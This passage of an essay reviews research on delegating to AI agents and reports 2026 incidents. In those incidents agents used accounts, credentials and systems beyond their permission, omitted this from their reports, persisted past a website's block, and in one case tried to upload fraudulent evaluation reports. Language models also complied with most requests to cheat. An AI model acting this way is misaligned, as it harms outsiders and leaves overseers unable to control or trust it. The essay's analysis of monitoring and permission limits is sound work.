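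Eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves reached the target. In 15 other groups, each player had to choose one of five simple programs to play for them, and 13 of those groups succeeded. Seven of the eight groups whose players set their program's rules also succeeded. Domingos and colleagues think people plan further ahead when they have to commit to a strategy, and worry less about betrayal when programs play for them.

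The samples were small, though. If two more of the groups that played for themselves had reached the target, their success rate would have been 83%, close to the 87% for groups that chose a program. Most players who delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time.

The improvement disappeared when three people played alongside three programs. In the groups that failed, 80% of the people thought the humans had contributed more, although the programs had contributed very slightly more. Those groups included only 15 people, but their answers suggest that people may blame a machine for a failure it did little to cause.

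People who delegate to other people may become more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, the published version of the study, cites an experiment by Hamman and co-workers in which people with money to share tended to choose human agents who would give away the least.

#### Dishonesty by vague instruction

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments, many of them based on a die-rolling task. Participants saw ten rolls and, for each, earned as many cents as the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

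In the first study, which had 597 participants, 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

- About 75% were honest when they had to state what the machine should report for each number.
- About 50% were honest when they chose a set of example reports to train it.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

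A second study let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues argue that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to state the lie explicitly.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates how many people meant to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have been classified as honest 14% of the time. But the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead, so the classification can't fully explain them.

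When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked machines about as often as they asked people. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. Language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-rolling task and about 60% in a second task, where people could hide income from a tax that went to the Red Cross.

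Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message was the most effective remedy. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was much less effective for most of the models, which were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. These models are now old, so current agents may comply more or less often. The finding about vague instructions is less likely to be out of date because it concerns people rather than models.

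An agent that always obeys can be reliable for its user but dangerous for everyone else. For example, if an operator tells it to falsify a tank's temperature log, it may do exactly as she asks and deceive the inspector who reads the log.

Dvorak and colleagues found no sign that people were less generous to a partner who chose to hand her decision to ChatGPT than to one whose decision ChatGPT took over at random. The study measured how people respond to someone who delegates, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that delegating can make people less honest.

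The group game and the die-rolling task differ in two ways that may explain their opposite results. Everyone in the group game stood to gain if the fund reached its target, whereas only the liar gained from a false die roll. Players in the group game had to commit to a definite strategy, while the dial let people be vague about what they wanted.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

An agent can also go wrong by doing more than its user asked. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was working on a trading program and needed to pay fees on a practice network, whose currency is worthless, but nobody had given it a funded account. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*, it checked 362 accounts and paid from one it had no permission to use.

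In its written reasoning, the model considered whether taking the cryptocurrency was ethical, then dismissed the concern because the money had no value and seemed abandoned. Its final report omitted where the money came from, and OpenAI discovered the incident only on 25 September. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, the company concluded that the model had acted on its own view of the likely harm instead of getting the owner's permission.

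The model finished the job, so it had the ability. Its failure was closer to a lack of integrity, which Mayer and colleagues define as keeping to principles that the trustor accepts. An ordinary success rate can hide this kind of failure or even rise because of it. Suppose an agent completes 95 out of 100 tasks, three of them by using somebody else's account. If it had respected the limits, it would have completed only 92 and scored lower.

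Graders can also miss how an agent got its answers. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes a model that kept trying after a government website blocked its request, and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The AI model that graded the task marked some of the answers correct and did not consistently flag how the first model had got them. In a hypothesis about the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested that agents learn to cheat when a grader rewards the result without noticing the cheating.

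By mid-October, OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents. In one that OpenAI classed as critical, a model that was supposed to look for public information got into an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. The model did not report what it had done to its evaluators.

Some cases were less serious. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that OpenAI's agents reached only public information on Securities and Exchange Commission websites, and that the company found no evidence of a security breach. At the Census Bureau, agents used login details they had found online to get data that was already public. The harm appears small judging only by what the agents obtained, but they used access that nobody had granted them.

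By contrast, a reviewer had given Meta's Muse agent permission to act without realising how much it covered. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that Muse accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. He had expected it to ask first, but had earlier chosen "Always" when it requested permission. Muse stayed within its formal authority, so this case is more like the students' regret than the OpenAI incidents. Meta said it would make the permission request clearer.

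#### What the companies changed

OpenAI restricted its agents' internet access, isolated them more strictly during tests and added monitoring. Anthropic, whose models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents, set explicit boundaries for its tests and added monitoring that can intervene while an agent is working. Meta says that Muse must get permission for sensitive actions, such as sending email or making purchases, and that it keeps a record of what the agent does.

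The Indian Express' *From Australia's Medicare to US government websites* reports that in September OpenAI's system flagged an agent's forbidden contact with an outside chatbot within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company had taken three months to find the unauthorised payment. Chetan Arora, a software engineering lecturer at Monash University, told the newspaper that companies should watch for agents that keep trying after a refusal. That would catch the hospital data case, but not an agent that is never blocked.

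The list of incidents can't show how often agents overstep, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs that went well, and the known OpenAI and Anthropic cases came largely from training and testing, where developers may give agents unusual tasks. The list is also incomplete. In October, Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reported that OpenAI had notified more than a hundred organisations and expected to spend months reviewing about 50 petabytes of records.

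### When agents delegate to agents

The operator's agent may ask a second agent to find the valve's part number and a third to place the order. If the second gets the number wrong, the third can do its own job correctly and still buy the wrong valve. The plant bears the loss, although it was the agents that relied on each other. An outsider who trusted no one may also suffer, like the person whose account the OpenAI model used.

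V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, describe four kinds of trust that can arise in such chains:

- **Assistive trust:** a person stays in charge and can check the agent's output before using it.
- **Delegated trust:** the agent has the authority to act, for example by changing code.
- **Process trust:** people or agents rely on work through repeated rounds of writing, testing and revision.
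- **Propagated trust:** the output outlasts the exchange that produced it, and others build on it.

Delegated and propagated trust are better understood as separate matters of how much freedom the agent has and whether its output lasts. If an agent changes a program without review and other agents then build on the change, the work involves both.

The framework is useful because the same output may need different evidence in different settings. A programmer who reads a correction before accepting it mainly needs to know whether it works and fits the rest of the program. If an agent installs the correction unread, she also needs to know how bad a failure could be and whether anyone would notice it. A wrong guess about the valve's size does no harm while agents are still discussing the design, but it becomes expensive once another agent orders pipes to match. V and colleagues offer no data,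 so it is still unknown whether using the framework helps teams catch more errors.

#### Who answers for failure

*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) starts from the rule that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. An operator's agent can promise to ask another agent for a part number, but it can't promise that the other agent will get it right. Burgess therefore thinks that whoever receives a service is responsible for planning for its failure, for example by arranging a second source.

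This is good advice for the operator if she knows about the other agents and can replace them. It is less fair if her agent chose them without telling her. It also assigns no responsibility to the account holder in the OpenAI case, who received no service from the model. Burgess separates this practical responsibility from moral blame, which he leaves to social norms and the law.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) takes a different approach, tying every agent to a human owner who answers for what it does. The two approaches can work together. If a supplier's agent sells the plant the wrong valve, the plant may have been unwise not to line up a second supplier, but the first supplier still owes it a refund.

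#### Whether reputation can work between agents

An agent could use another agent's record to predict how well that agent will do a job. This requires a lasting identity to attach the record to, a way to tell when an update has made the record out of date, and honest reports. On 6 October, according to Financiarul, an OpenAI model whose job was to check results tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

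Reputation is harder to use as a deterrent with agents than with people. A diamond merchant who cheats loses his trading partners, but if an agent's owner can register the same agent under a new name for $100, theft costs the owner only $100. Tying agents to identifiable owners would make this harder, and the owner, unlike the agent, has money and future business to lose.

### Proposed rules for delegation

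*Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes limits on the authority an agent can receive from a user and pass on to other agents. A user can restrict the agent to certain actions or files, let it act only under certain conditions, and cap the number of times the authority can pass from one agent to the next. The operator might let her agent buy valves, but only from approved suppliers, and involve at most one other agent. The paper emphasizes limiting access to resources over listing every forbidden action, because an agent can do too many different things to list.

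*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that authority must be contained at every link in a chain, so that no agent can pass on more than it has. If *A*₀ is the set of actions the operator allows her agent and *A*₁ the set it allows the next one, then

*A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀.

This prevents authority from growing as it moves down the chain, but it doesn't by itself limit the total. An agent permitted to spend $50,000 could permit two others to spend $50,000 each. Neither would have more authority than the first, but together they could spend $100,000. Spending limits therefore need a shared budget as well as containment.

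The permission described in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* also expires. An owner called Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, and she can cancel the permission sooner if the agent misbehaves. This limits how long she is at risk, but cancelling can't reverse trades the agent has already made. The agent could also lose the whole $50,000 on foolish trades without breaking a rule.

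Rules like these control only the authority that people hand over. In several of the 2026 incidents, agents used access that nobody had given them, so limits on their formal permissions would have helped only alongside measures that blocked other ways of getting access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* discusses the extreme case of agents that choose their own sub-goals without checks. People would have to trust such agents to make moral decisions, an ability the paper judges to be severely lacking in current agents.

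Users also have to be willing to set the rules. *Assistant or Actor?* suggests permissions like those on a phone, so that an agent might always ask before sending an email but never before searching files. The paper warns that people given too many options may allow everything or refuse everything. The keyboard seller had only one setting to choose, and he still misunderstood what "Always" would allow.
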